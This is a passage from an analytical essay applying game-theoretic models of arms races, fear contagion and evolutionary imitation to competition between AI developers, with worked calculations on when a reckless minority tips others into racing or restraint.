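Both models assume that types are independent. Baliga and Sjöström defend this assumption for arms races on the grounds that the appeal of new weapons depends on things peculiar to each country, such as a leader's taste for prestige or the need to please some group of supporters. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009), they drop it, noting that when two countries quarrel over an oil field, the field's value affects how hostile both are. AI developers are closer to this case because they share evidence and have similar investors.

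They find that correlation has an ambiguous effect. It makes a nervous player think its rival is quite likely to be an outright aggressor. But strong correlation also leaves the players less uncertain about each other, and more than one equilibrium may survive.

The earlier numbers illustrate both effects. Suppose the two developers' costs are almost identical, and each is equally likely to have the lower one. The most nervous moderate, with a cost just above 0.05, now sees about a 50 percent chance that its rival is an unconditional racer, compared with 5.6 percent before, so the chain starts much faster. But at every step, the next developer in line still sees only about a 50 percent chance that its rival's cost is lower than its own, so it is forced to race only if its cost is below 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.525. Developers with higher costs, about 42 percent of the population, can restrain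 if they trust each other, whereas none of them could with independent types.

Baliga and Sjöström show that the chain also cannot take hold if one player's preferences are common knowledge. Suppose everyone can see that one developer's cost is above 0.103, as it would be 89 percent of the time in the example. A moderate rival can then safely choose restraint. The first developer knows this, so it has to fear only the 5.6 percent chance that its rival is an unconditional racer, which isn't enough to make it race. The chain stops after one round, even though the rival's type is still hidden.

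The players also meet only once, whereas AI developers watch each other over many releases. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) add an earlier stage in which each side decides whether to mobilise, which it must do before it can attack. If aggressors are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the calmest moderates do not mobilise, and moderates who have mobilised do not attack them. When two nervous moderates meet, both still mobilise, and each attacks after seeing that the other has mobilised. Under some conditions, exchanging messages beforehand can also stop fear from spreading.

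Repeated dealings do not guarantee peace, though. The same survey cites a 2010 model by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel in which, under certain conditions, two sides cannot keep the peace even if they face each other indefinitely.

### How many steps do people take?

The chain also needs *common knowledge of rationality*, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Each further round uses another layer of this knowledge. Schaefer and Sohn say players need no other knowledge, but their players also know exactly how modesty is distributed in the population. AI developers don't have comparable knowledge of one another.

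Probably no one follows such a chain of reasoning for 13 rounds, let alone 45. Vanderschraaf considers common rationality an unrealistic assumption for people without a government, and Baliga and Sjöström say that their survey leaves out bounded rationality. If everyone in the first example stopped after three rounds, only 17.6 percent would race, and both developers would show restraint in about 68 percent of pairs. With one racer in 900, three rounds would bring the share racing to only 0.4 percent. The claim that even a tiny share of racers is enough is therefore the one that relies most on unlimited reasoning.

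Laboratory evidence gives this objection some indirect support. Schaefer and Sohn cite coordination-game experiments by John Van Huyck and colleagues (1997), in which the equilibrium people reached depended strongly on earlier play. They also cite Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) as evidence that people who can communicate are overwhelmingly likely to reach the better equilibrium. So people seem to be guided by experience and by what others tell them, not just by the payoffs. But a plain coordination game has more than one equilibrium even for perfect reasoners, so these results cannot show how far people would follow a chain of reasoning that leads to only one.

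One reply is that people who stop reasoning after three rounds expect 11.4 percent of rivals to race, when 17.6 percent do. If they notice the error, the next most nervous moderates will race next time, and racing will gradually spread through experience as it would have through further reasoning. Vanderschraaf found a similar collapse in simulations where players learn only from experience. This reply is weaker for AI, because a developer with four or five rivals cannot easily tell 11 percent from 18.

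The chain of reasoning starts from the assumption that every moderate restrains, but developers may start from a less hopeful one. A developer with no idea what to expect might begin by giving its rival an even chance of racing. In the first example, it would then race if its cost were below 0.525, so 58 percent of types would race after one step of reasoning. After two more steps, 76 percent would. Shallow reasoning therefore protects restraint only among developers who trusted each other to begin with.

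The number of rivals may matter even more. Baliga and Sjöström's game has two players, but suppose a developer has five rivals and a single racer among them does the full harm. If 5.6 percent of types race, the chance that at least one of the five rivals races is 25 percent. The share racing goes from 5.6 percent to 32 percent, 96 percent and 100 percent, in four rounds instead of thirteen. If one type in 900 races at the start, it takes six rounds instead of 45. A few steps of reasoning would then be nearly enough to make everyone race. If the harm were proportional to the share of rivals racing, racing would spread as slowly with five rivals as with one.

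## Which population mixes keep restraint and which lose it

In the populations that collapsed in the last section, nobody would hold back against a rival that was sure to race, and many moderates were almost racers themselves. If either condition changes, the same number of unconditional racers can do far less damage.

### Developers that hold back regardless

Baliga and Sjöström also consider populations in which the highest cost of racing, c̄, exceeds d, the loss from being left behind. Developers with costs above d are unconditional restrainers. They hold back even if they expect others to race, so the chain of developers racing out of fear stops before it includes everyone.

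A short calculation shows where. Let R be the share of unconditional racers, N the share of unconditional restrainers and M the share of moderates, so that R + M + N = 1. If developers expect a share s of their rivals to race, moderates race when their cost is below μ + s(d − μ). Moderates' costs run evenly from μ to d, so exactly a share s of the moderates will race. The expectation comes true when:

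s = R + Ms

Since 1 − M equals R + N, this gives:

s = R / (R + N)

In terms of costs, R is μ/c̄ and N is (c̄ − d)/c̄, so the share racing is μ/(c̄ − d + μ). With μ = 0.05 and d = 1, as before, the results are:

| Highest cost c̄ | Unconditional racers | Unconditional restrainers | Share that ends up racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 1.2 | 4.2% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 50% |
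| 1 | 5% | 0% | 100% |

From the top row to the bottom, the share of unconditional racers only doubles, but the share of all developers who race rises from about one in twenty to everyone. The share who race depends on the ratio of unconditional racers to unconditional restrainers, because the moderates divide in the same ratio. A population with more unconditional racers can therefore show more restraint. If 1 percent of developers always race and 1 percent never do, half of the population races, but if 20 percent always race and 60 percent never do, only a quarter does.

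This restraint doesn't require developers to trust each other at the start. Suppose everyone in the top row's population begins by expecting every rival to race. Half of the developers still hold back, so the expected share racing can be at most 50 percent. The calmer moderates then hold back too, and the share falls to 26 percent, then 15, then 10, and eventually 4.8. Starting from complete trust leads to the same 4.8 percent, and three rounds of reasoning bring the share to 4.3 percent, so the result depends little on developers reasoning through dozens of steps.

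Baliga and Sjöström note that a larger d makes players more fearful and leads to more conflict. With c̄ at 1.2, raising d from 1 to 1.1 increases the share racing from 20 to 33 percent, and raising it to 1.2 makes everyone race. The share of unconditional racers stays at 4.2 percent, so the change comes from the developers least inclined to race, who would once have accepted being left behind but no longer will. Someone who persuades developers that the winner will shut out everyone else could therefore cause a race without making any of them reckless.

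The protection is also much weaker when there are several rivals and one racer is enough to do the full harm. With five rivals, moderates respond to the chance that at least one rival races, so the condition becomes s = R + M[1 − (1 − s)⁵]. For the population in the top row, this means about 48 percent of developers race. Half of the developers still never race, but nearly all the moderates do.

No one knows how many AI developers are unconditional restrainers. A company counts as one only if it considers racing worse than losing to a rival that races. People who hold that view may be less likely than others to found a frontier AI company.

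### Few moderates near the edge

Every player in Schaefer and Sohn's model would race against a rival that was certain to race, so universal racing is always an equilibrium. But there can be a second equilibrium with some restraint if few moderates are close to being racers. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge this possibility, though their worked examples are of other populations. The figures below come from applying their formula to new populations and are not their results.

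Let modesty, α, run evenly from 0.3 to 2. Players below 1/3 are unconditional racers, and they make up 2 percent of this population. The share of players with modesty of at least α is (2 − α)/1.7. As before, partial restraint is possible only if some player's trust threshold equals the share of players at least as modest as itself:

(2 − α) / 1.7 = 1/2 + 1/(6α)

Multiplying both sides by 1.7α and collecting terms gives:

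α² − 1.15α + 0.283 = 0

The solutions are α ≈ 0.358 and α ≈ 0.792. In the first case about 97 percent of players restrain, and in the second about 71 percent do.

These two equilibria behave very differently when expectations are slightly off. The table starts from three expected levels of restraint and shows how much restraint each would produce, how much that new level would produce in turn, and so on.

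| Round | Starting at 100% | Starting at 75% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 78.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 83.2% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 88.1% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 91.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 94.3% | 0% |

The *tipping point* is 71 percent. Any expectation of restraint above that leads to 97 percent restraint, and any expectation below it leads to none. If two fields had identical developers, but one expected 75 percent restraint and the other 70, the first would end up with almost complete restraint and the second with a universal race.

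If modesty ranges only from 0.3 to 1, the corresponding equation is α² − 0.65α + 0.117 = 0, which has no solution. Starting from complete trust, restraint falls to 95 percent, then 90, 84, 72, 35 and finally zero.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because unconditional racers make up 4.8 percent of the second population and only 2 percent of the first. Letting modesty range from 0.25 to 2 in the first population raises its share of racers to 4.8 percent as well. About 91 percent restraint is then stable there, with a tipping point near 73 percent, while the second population loses all restraint with the same share of racers.

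The explanation lies just above α = 1/3, the edge between racers and moderates. If there are no racers, a player at the edge needs to be 100 percent sure of its rival, and 100 percent of players are at least as modest as it is. Both numbers are lower for slightly more modest players. The trust threshold falls at a rate of 1/(6α²), which is 1.5 at the edge, and the share of players at least that modest falls at a rate of one divided by the width of the range.

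When modesty runs from 1/3 to 2, the share of players above a given level of modesty falls by 0.6 per unit of modesty, while thresholds fall by 1.5. Players just above the edge therefore need less restraint from others than there is, so restraint can survive a few racers. Each percentage point of lost restraint at first leads only another 0.6/1.5, or 0.4, of a point of players to abandon restraint, and the losses die out.

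When modesty runs from 1/3 to 1, the second rate is also 1.5. Each lost point costs another full point at the edge and more than that further up, where thresholds fall more slowly. This is the population that Schaefer and Sohn use to show that an arbitrarily small share of racers can destroy all restraint. It has no slack at all, so the result is correct but depends on a very special case. (With modesty from 0.3 to 1, the second rate is 1.43, which leaves a little slack at the edge, but not enough to make up for the 4.8 percent who race anyway.)

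Even a small extension of the range changes the result. If modesty runs up to 1.1, restraint can survive until unconditional racers exceed about 0.2 percent of the population. That limit rises to 3.3 percent if the range ends at 1.5, and to 7.7 percent if it ends at 2. The number of racers matters mostly near the limit. When the range ends at 2, the share of players who can still restrain falls from about 80 percent to zero as the share of racers crosses 7.7 percent.

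Schaefer and Sohn say that their condition for collapse roughly means the population is "not too altruistic". That is a little misleading, because average modesty doesn't determine whether restraint collapses. Suppose that 2 percent of players are unconditional racers, 43 percent have modesty spread evenly between 1/3 and 0.35, and the other 55 percent have a modesty of 2. On average, these players are more modest than the population spread evenly from 0.3 to 2. Yet the 2 percent are enough to make most of the 43 percent race, and the rest of that group soon follows. Only 55 percent are then still holding back, and even players with a modesty of 2 need to expect 58 percent to do so, so they race too.

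An AI developer is close to abandoning restraint when it finds racing alone almost as attractive as restraining together. A field with one reckless company and several developers like this is in more danger than a field where the others care a great deal about joint restraint.

### Gaps between types

Fear can also fail to spread when a few racers aren't enough to frighten anyone else into racing. In the first example of contagion, costs of racing ran evenly from 0 to 0.9, and 5.6 percent of developers were unconditional racers. The second round of reasoning drew in developers with costs between 0.05 and 0.103, about 6 percent of the population, and the chain eventually reached everyone. If those developers had costs of 0.9 instead, there would be just as many unconditional racers, but a 5.6 percent chance of meeting one would no longer make anyone else race. Everyone except the unconditional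 racers could then restrain.

A gap this narrow gives little safety, though. If moderates estimated the share of racers at 6 percent instead of 5.6, the developers just beyond the gap would race, and the chain would continue to the end. If the gap were wider, with no developer's cost between 0.05 and 0.3, even the most nervous moderate could tolerate a 26 percent chance that a rival would race.

Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), discussed earlier, includes only greedy and peaceful states, so it has no intermediate types through which the fear could spread.

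Kydd's states can still frighten each other, for a different reason. Each has private but unreliable information about what the other wants, so some peaceful states are trusting and others fearful, and neither side can tell which kind it faces. A military build-up then makes a rival more suspicious even if everyone reasons correctly. A peaceful state can sometimes reduce the suspicion by not building weapons, and Kydd finds that this is especially likely when the state is weak, or when arming is expensive and war is damaging for it. But the concession has to carry some military risk, because a greedy state would also make one without that risk. Two peaceful states can therefore still misjudge each other, even though a gap between types stops fear from spreading through the population.

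Whether AI developers are more like Kydd's two kinds of state or an even spread depends on what each developer thinks its rivals might be like. The actual costs of five or six companies will always have gaps between them, but a developer who is very unsure about its rivals may consider almost any cost possible. Baliga and Sjöström describe an even spread as the case of greatest uncertainty, and they show that their multiplier condition fails when players are nearly certain of each other's costs. For instance, suppose every developer were 95 percent sure that a rival's cost lay between 0.4 and 0.5. Even if all rivals outside that range raced, only developers with costs below about 0.1 would have reason to join them, so no chain could start.

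Knowledge of one's rivals is therefore useful even when it doesn't reveal which ones are reckless. A developer that can't rule out that a rival is reckless may still show restraint because it knows that a rival that isn't reckless won't be easily frightened.

### Is a reckless minority needed at all?

Moehler thinks Hobbes needs no reckless players to explain why people without a government fail to cooperate. Hobbes's second law of nature tells people to give up their right to all things if others will do the same, and his third tells them to keep their agreements. Because Hobbes separates these laws, Moehler concludes that people without a government face only a problem of assurance. Prudent people would all lay down their rights if they could be sure others would too. The person who breaks agreements for gain, whom Hobbes calls the "Foole", becomes a problem only after society exists.

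Schaefer and Sohn reply that both laws might address problems that people already face without a government. They also think Moehler goes too far when he moves foolish and aggressive people out of the state of nature proper and into what he calls an "extended" one.

In a footnote, Moehler gives each player 4 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 0 for joint racing and −2 for restraining alone, which makes the trust threshold 2/3. If all moderates had these payoffs and trusted one another, they could restrain even if nearly a third of their rivals were reckless. A few reckless players would therefore not explain a war in his game. The moderates would have to distrust one another for some other reason, and the payoffs alone do not provide one.

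Hobbes also gives other reasons for war. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he says that competition for riches, honour and command leads to war because each competitor gets what he wants by killing, subduing, supplanting or repelling the other. Schaefer and Sohn point out that he says this before introducing anyone who enjoys conquest. In chapter 13, he again explains pre-emptive attack before mentioning such people. Concern for reputation also sets modest people against each other.

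Eggers traces the distrust to goods that people need to survive but cannot share. When two people need the same such good, joint restraint is impossible, so the three games described at the start of this discussion do not apply. Eggers thinks that even local or occasional shortages are enough to make people generally afraid of each other, and that this fear leads moderates to attack even when they could have shared.

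This removes the need for people who love conquest, but arguably not the need for unconditional racers. Someone who must seize a thing or die will attack whatever the other person does. Similarly, if an AI developer believed that only one company could hold a prize and that it would not survive without that prize, its circumstances would make it race even if its wishes were modest. Its rivals would have as much to fear as if it loved winning.

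Schaefer and Sohn face a similar objection, because their model also dispenses with lovers of conquest but not with unconditional racers. They answer by distinguishing three levels at which a model could avoid depending on such players:

- At the weakest level, an arbitrarily small share of them is enough to cause war.
- At the middle level, that share is enough even if nobody ever meets one of them.
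- At the strongest level, war comes about whether or not there are any.

They place their own model at the middle level and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's simulations, in which war generally needs at least a few dominators, at the weakest. Only Moehler's assurance game reaches the strongest level. But Schaefer and Sohn have already faulted that game because joint restraint is one of its equilibria, so it shows only that war is possible without racers.

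They leave open whether anyone could show war to be inevitable when no unconditional racers exist. This can't be shown for games like theirs, where players meet only once, if everyone knows that all players prefer joint restraint to racing alone. In that case nobody gains by racing when all the others restrain, so universal restraint is an equilibrium. Unconditional racers, real or suspected, can remove that equilibrium and make a race the only possible outcome. Without them, a model needs some other reason for moderates to be unsure of each other, such as the false alarms in Schelling's model.

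### What removing the reckless would secure

If every unconditional racer in a field were removed or turned into a moderate, and everybody knew it, restraint by all would be an equilibrium in every population described here. The developers would not necessarily reach it.

In the population with modesty from 0.3 to 2, removing the reckless racers, who make up 2 percent of developers, raises the stable level of restraint from 97 to 100 percent but lowers the tipping point only from 71 to 70 percent. If the remaining developers expected just 60 percent of their rivals to show restraint, they would still all end up racing. To avoid that, they would need a reason to expect more restraint from each other, and removing a few racers does not by itself give them one.

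When modesty goes no higher than 1, removing the racers has even less effect. Restraint is certain to collapse while they are present, and after they are removed it survives only if every player is completely sure of all the others.

Removing the unconditional racers reduces racing far more when some developers hold back whatever others do. In the population with 4.8 percent unconditional racers and 4.8 percent unconditional restrainers, half of all developers race. Without the unconditional racers, the formula gives a racing share of zero whatever the developers expected at the start, provided they follow the reasoning far enough. Removing only half of the unconditional racers would reduce the share from 50 to 33 percent. Doubling the number of unconditional restrainers would have the same effect, and might be easier than changing the mind of a developer that wants to race.

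## Learning and imitation in simulated populations

Fear can spread even among players who never work through a chain of reasoning. Suppose each player starts with a rough guess about how others behave, acts on it, sees what its next rival does and adjusts the guess. A moderate that happens to meet several racers will start to race, and its rivals will then see more racing.

In *War or peace?*, Vanderschraaf (2006) based a model of life without government on this idea. He objects that earlier analyses gave everyone the same preferences. He argues that once players differ, nobody can prove in advance how anarchy will turn out without unrealistic assumptions about what the players all know. The players in his model have no common knowledge of one another's preferences or rationality.

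### Players who learn from encounters

Vanderschraaf calls this the *variable anticipation threshold* model, after "anticipation", Hobbes's word for attacking first. The anticipation threshold is 100 percent minus the trust threshold, so a moderate that must be 80 percent sure of a rival's restraint has an anticipation threshold of 20 percent.

According to Schaefer and Sohn, the players receive payoffs that vary at random, so two moderates can have very different thresholds. The players then meet blindly and change their behavior as they learn which actions bring higher payoffs. Their learning is *myopic*, meaning they look no further than the next encounter.

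Some of Vanderschraaf's examples end in peace and others in war, depending on the initial conditions. He finds that a small percentage of dominators can be enough to cause universal war, because the other players gradually come to behave like them. He concludes that war is inevitable in most realistic circumstances.

He also makes the stronger claim, which Schaefer and Sohn quote, that the presence of dominators is "both a sufficient and a necessary condition" for destabilizing peace. They shorten this to "no dominators, no war", which goes too far because a population without dominators may never have been at peace.

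A small example shows the difference. It borrows its learning rule from *Interpersonal trust* (2024), a later model in which players estimate how likely a random stranger is to act trustingly, and then do whatever is best for one round. After each encounter, they revise the estimate like this:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest observation

Here the estimate is the chance that a rival races, and the latest observation is 1 if the last rival raced and 0 if it held back. The weight w sets how much one encounter counts. In the 2024 model, whose payoffs are partly random, players provably end up either always trusting or never trusting.

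Suppose every player is a moderate with an anticipation threshold of 20 percent, and w is 0.1. If they all start with an estimate of 15 percent, they hold back and see only restraint, so their estimates fall to 13.5 percent, then 12.2, and eventually to zero. If they start at 25 percent, they race and see only racing, so their estimates rise to 32.5 percent, then 39.3, and eventually to 100. The second population ends in war even though it has no dominators, so dominators are necessary only to break a peace that already exists.

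Suppose 5 percent of the players are unconditional racers and the moderates start with a correct estimate of that share. A moderate that meets a racer raises its estimate to 14.5 percent. If it meets another within its next three encounters, which happens about one time in seven, its estimate passes 20 percent and it starts to race. It stops after one or two peaceful encounters, but by then it has raced against another player.

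By a rough calculation, bad luck of this kind would keep a little over 1 percent of the moderates racing at any one time. Players would then see about 6 percent racing instead of 5, which makes further runs of bad luck more likely. With these numbers, the share of racers seems to keep rising until nearly everyone races. If the moderates had known the true share of racers and trusted each other, they could all have held back, since 5 percent is far below their threshold.

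The collapse depends on how quickly the moderates learn. If w were 0.02, an estimate would almost never rise from 5 percent to 20 percent, and the moderates would keep holding back. So a small share of racers is not always enough to cause a collapse in a model like this one, but it is enough if moderates overreact to recent events or if some of them have thresholds close to zero, like the most nervous moderates in the populations that unravelled by pure reasoning.

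Recovery is also slower than collapse. Meeting two racers in a row is enough to raise this moderate's estimate from 5 percent to above its threshold. Once the moderate is certain that everyone races, it needs 16 peaceful encounters in a row before it holds back again.

Schaefer and Sohn have two reservations about simulations in general: they show statistical regularities rather than proving a result with certainty, and their results can depend on the starting population, which the modeller has to justify. They exempt Vanderschraaf from the second reservation because he finds that any share of dominators leads to war. But Vanderschraaf himself says that the initial conditions determine whether his examples end in peace or war, so the exemption is too generous. He answers the first reservation better, by pointing out that a proof has to assume common knowledge of rationality, which his players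 do without.

Vanderschraaf's related paper *Game theory meets threshold analysis* considers the opposite change. Game theorists usually conclude that war is inevitable in anarchy, while people who study revolutions conclude that an uprising can succeed once enough others join in. The two problems have much the same structure, and he argues that one model combining beliefs with thresholds can account for both. Developers who have settled into racing could in principle return to restraint in the same way, if enough of them visibly held back.

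### Copying success

Vanderschraaf quotes the philosopher David Hume, who gives two reasons why one person's injustice leads to another's. People imitate the unjust person, and they also see from his example that they would be dupes if they alone held back. The moderates in the example above respond only to the danger of being a dupe. *Evolutionary game theory* models imitation by having players compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

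Learning and imitation can lead to different outcomes. With the dollar payoffs used earlier, a racer always earns one dollar more than a restrainer facing the same mix of rivals (3 against 2 if a rival restrains, 1 against 0 if it races). If players copy whoever earns most, a single racer is enough to lead everyone to race eventually, however modest the players are. But if players judge by their own satisfaction, those with a modesty of 1 would restrain as long as two-thirds of their rivals did.

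A moderate developer might race even though it is not afraid, because its managers or investors judge it against its fastest rival's revenue.

### A race with safe and unsafe moves

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied evolutionary game theory to AI. In the basic version of the model, two developers race to complete a number of development steps. At each step, a developer can play SAFE, which costs something and moves it forward at normal speed, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward s times as fast. Each step earns a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Developers that finish together share the prize.

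A developer that never takes precautions has a chance p of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings, and one that skips precautions half the time has half that chance. At each step, others may also catch a developer skipping precautions, and it then earns nothing for that step.

There are three strategies:

- always safe
- always unsafe
- conditionally safe, which means playing SAFE in the first round and then copying the other developer's previous move.

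Han and colleagues calculate how often each strategy appears in the long run in a population of 100 players, who mostly copy successful strategies and occasionally try a different one at random.

The results depend on how soon the race will end. If the end is near, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way, so these can be left out to simplify the algebra. Payoffs are scaled so that each developer gets 1 if both are safe. If both are unsafe, they finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability p, so each gets s(1 − p) on average. If only one is unsafe, it wins the whole prize, worth 2s(1 − p) on average, and the safe developer gets nothing.

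Two safe developers are therefore better off than two unsafe ones when:

p > 1 − 1/s

That doesn't mean safe play will spread. For a safe strategy to win out under imitation, it has to do better than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a property called *risk dominance*. Adding up the payoffs against one rival of each kind gives:

1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)

which is the same as:

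p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Safe play is better for the developers and spreads when the chance of disaster is above 78 percent, and the same is true of unsafe play when the chance is below 33 percent. Between the limits, all would do better by being safe, but unsafe play takes over. The authors call this the dilemma zone and say that regulation is needed there. In their calculations, unsafe play prevailed when the chance of disaster was 60 percent, and the safe and conditionally safe strategies prevailed when it was 90 percent.

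The dilemma zone contains two quite different games, as the payoffs for s = 1.5 show:

| Chance of disaster p | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Both safe | Safe alone | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | Racing together beats restraining together |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game, trust threshold 82% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game, trust threshold 18% |

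At 50 percent, every developer would rather be the only one racing than have everyone show restraint. All of them therefore race unconditionally, and there is no moderate majority for a few reckless developers to influence. At 70 percent, all of them are moderates, but they are so nervous that unsafe play spreads anyway. Developers switch from one type to the other at 67 percent. Reassurance could work above that level, but below it only a change in the payoffs would.

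Conditional safety does not change these limits in a short race, probably because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it, so matching its speed from the second round on is too late to win the prize. Retaliation is more useful in a long race, where developers depend on what they earn at each step. Conditionally safe players do better there against unsafe ones than always-safe players do, as long as corner-cutting is hard to detect. When detection is likely, always-safe players do better, because they collect the whole benefit of a step whenever an unsafe rival is caught.

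In long races, safe strategies can spread even when unsafe play would give everyone a higher payoff, and Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should then be encouraged. With their usual figures and a detection rate of 50 percent, two safe developers get 1 each per step and two unsafe ones get 1.5(1 − p) each, where p is the chance of disaster, so unsafe play gives more if p is below a third. The advice to encourage risk is the weakest part of the paper because it measures social welfare by the players' average payoff. That average leaves out harm to people outside the race, which is a large part of what worries people about AI.

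More developers make safe play harder to sustain. Han and colleagues say that their results hold for larger numbers of developers, except that the upper limit of the dilemma zone changes. With five developers, and the unsafe ones sharing the prize, the same test gives an upper limit of 94 percent instead of 78, while the lower limit stays at 33. Almost any realistic danger would then be too small for safe play to spread unaided.

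### Unequal connections

In that model, everyone is equally likely to compete with and copy everyone else. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same race on networks, where players compete only with their neighbours and copy only them. They keep just the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies. At each step, a random player A compares its total payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of a random neighbour B, and copies B's strategy with probability:

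1 / (1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B)))

The number β sets how strongly success counts. With β = 1, the value used in the simulations, a player copies a neighbour that is ahead by 2 88 percent of the time and still copies one that is behind by 2 12 percent of the time.

On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results are almost the same as when everybody meets everybody. They differ greatly on *scale-free* networks, where most players have few links but a small number, called hubs, have very many. In short races on these networks, unsafe play is much rarer, and regulation is still needed, but over a smaller range of risks. The effect is strongest when a player's neighbours also tend to be neighbours of each other. In long races, unequal connections mostly encourage risk-taking where it benefits the players, but occasionally also where it doesn't.

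The payoffs for p = 50 percent suggest that hubs favour safety in a short race because unsafe hubs eventually look less successful than safe ones. A hub with 50 safe neighbours earns 50 if it is safe and 75 if it is unsafe. But neighbours imitate a successful hub, and once all the neighbours of an unsafe hub have copied it, it earns only 37.5. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it still earns 50.

All this depends on payoffs adding up across links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's total by its number of neighbours, the benefit of unequal connections largely vanishes. This seriously limits how far the result applies to AI, because a laboratory that competes with ten others for one decisive prize can win it only once. A firm that sells in ten separate markets, however, might profit in each of them.

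The simulations also include "zealots", players that always stay safe, placed first in the best-connected positions, or hubs. In a short race within the dilemma zone, overall safety rises sharply as the hubs become zealots, rises less as moderately connected players do, and then levels off. In a long race, a single zealot in the largest hub (0.1 percent of the population) makes everyone safe in most runs, even where the players would be better off taking risks.

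The zealots here are all safe, but a permanently reckless hub would be closer to the question of what one reckless developer can do. The same arithmetic suggests that such a hub would do a lot of local damage. Even after its 50 neighbours had copied it, it would earn 37.5, while a neighbour with only two links could earn at most 3, so neighbours that compared themselves with the hub would keep copying it. An ordinary unsafe hub eventually changes when a safe neighbour overtakes it, but a fixed one never would. How far the damage would spread depends on whether the hub's neighbours also had links to successful safe hubs.

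### Three kinds of variety

It is easy to read these models as if they were all about a reckless minority. In fact they vary different things:

| Model | Preferences | Strategies | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderschraaf | Moderates and dominators, with varied payoffs | Each player acts on its own experience | Players meet blindly |
| Han and colleagues | The same for everyone | Three, spread by copying | Everyone can meet everyone |
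| Cimpeanu and colleagues | The same for everyone | Two, spread by copying, plus some fixed safe players | From equal to very unequal |

An always-unsafe player in Han and colleagues' model has the same interests as everyone else and will drop its strategy if others do better, so it is not an unconditional racer in the sense used here. At a disaster chance of 90 percent, a lone unsafe player earns 0.3 while the safe ones around it earn about 1, so it soon copies them. A dominator in its place would go on racing. Of the three models, only Vanderschraaf's has players who want something different from the rest, so only it bears directly on Hobbes's argument. The other two show what happens when ordinary players find that cutting corners earns them more.

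The reason racing spreads matters for policy. A small change in payoffs can reverse the spread if players race because it earns higher payoffs, and in that case no particular group is responsible. If racing instead spreads from players with unusual preferences, the same change might stop the imitators but not the original racers.

### From large populations to a few companies

All of this is theoretical groundwork. Han and colleagues used a model because there were not enough data on the AI race itself. Arnold (2013) reviews the many models that followed Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and finds that hardly any have been applicable to real cases. As his title, *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, suggests, such models are better at showing that something could happen than that it does. Experiments, such as the one Domingos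 and Han ran in 2026, are needed to find out whether people learn and copy in these ways.

Some of the assumptions are plainly wrong for AI developers, and they don't all err in the same direction. One is that players meet strangers at random, when leading developers repeatedly face the same few rivals. *Role of Social Structure*, a set of simulations in which pairs of players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, suggests that lasting patterns of interaction are crucial to sustaining cooperation. If so, assuming random meetings would exaggerate the danger.

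But lasting ties also mean that the other developers keep meeting the racer. In a large population with 5 percent racers, a moderate meets a racer in about one of every twenty encounters. In a field of five developers with one racer, each moderate always sees one of its four rivals racing. If it averaged what it saw, its estimate of how often rivals race would settle around 25 percent, and a moderate with an anticipation threshold of 20 percent would race. Recognising individuals would let it see that the other three were holding back, but this helps only if one racer can't cause the full harm alone.

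Real players can also avoid known aggressors. Majeski's *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* simulates states of unequal power in several games, including the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. Unequal power made cooperation more likely, and so did letting states choose their partners. AI developers can choose their partners but not their competitors, so a company that refuses all dealings with a reckless rival will still lose customers to it.

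Having only a few companies causes a different problem. In a large population, racing can spread by a fraction of a percent at a time, as it did in the learning example, but with five companies every step is large. If one company races, 75 percent of each other company's rivals are still restrained, and if a second joins it, that share falls to 50 percent for the remaining three. In the earlier population whose tipping point was 71 percent, one racer would not have been enough to tip expectations, but two would. The outcome then depends on the circumstances and personalities of one or two companies, and an average over thousands of simulated players gives little information about those.

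Real developers also have very few cases to learn from. The simulated players compare average payoffs, which already include the disasters, while a real developer sees only what has happened so far. If unsafe work ends in disaster one time in ten, three developers that try it independently will all escape about 73 percent of the time. Developers that copy success would then conclude that precautions were a waste of money, even if the true risk was far too high. If a disaster were large enough to end the race for everybody, no developer could use the lesson.

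## When disaster is shared: whether others copy a racer or slow down

The prospect of a disaster that would ruin every developer can affect how they act. In most of the models so far, a reckless developer frightens others into racing, but it might frighten them into holding back if racing together is dangerous enough.

### Copying and backing down

Schelling described two situations that show the difference. In one, a homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggle over a house by letter, and each can mail a final offer he cannot take back. Mailing one helps him if the other side has not done the same, but if both mail one, there is no sale.

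Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, link the burglar to the assurance game and the haggling to *chicken*. A player in chicken ranks the outcomes like this:

race alone > both restrain > restrain alone > both race

Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, call this type of player opportunistic. The table compares an opportunist with a moderate, with 4 again the best outcome:

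| Rival's choice | Moderate restrains | Moderate races | Opportunist restrains | Opportunist races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrains** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
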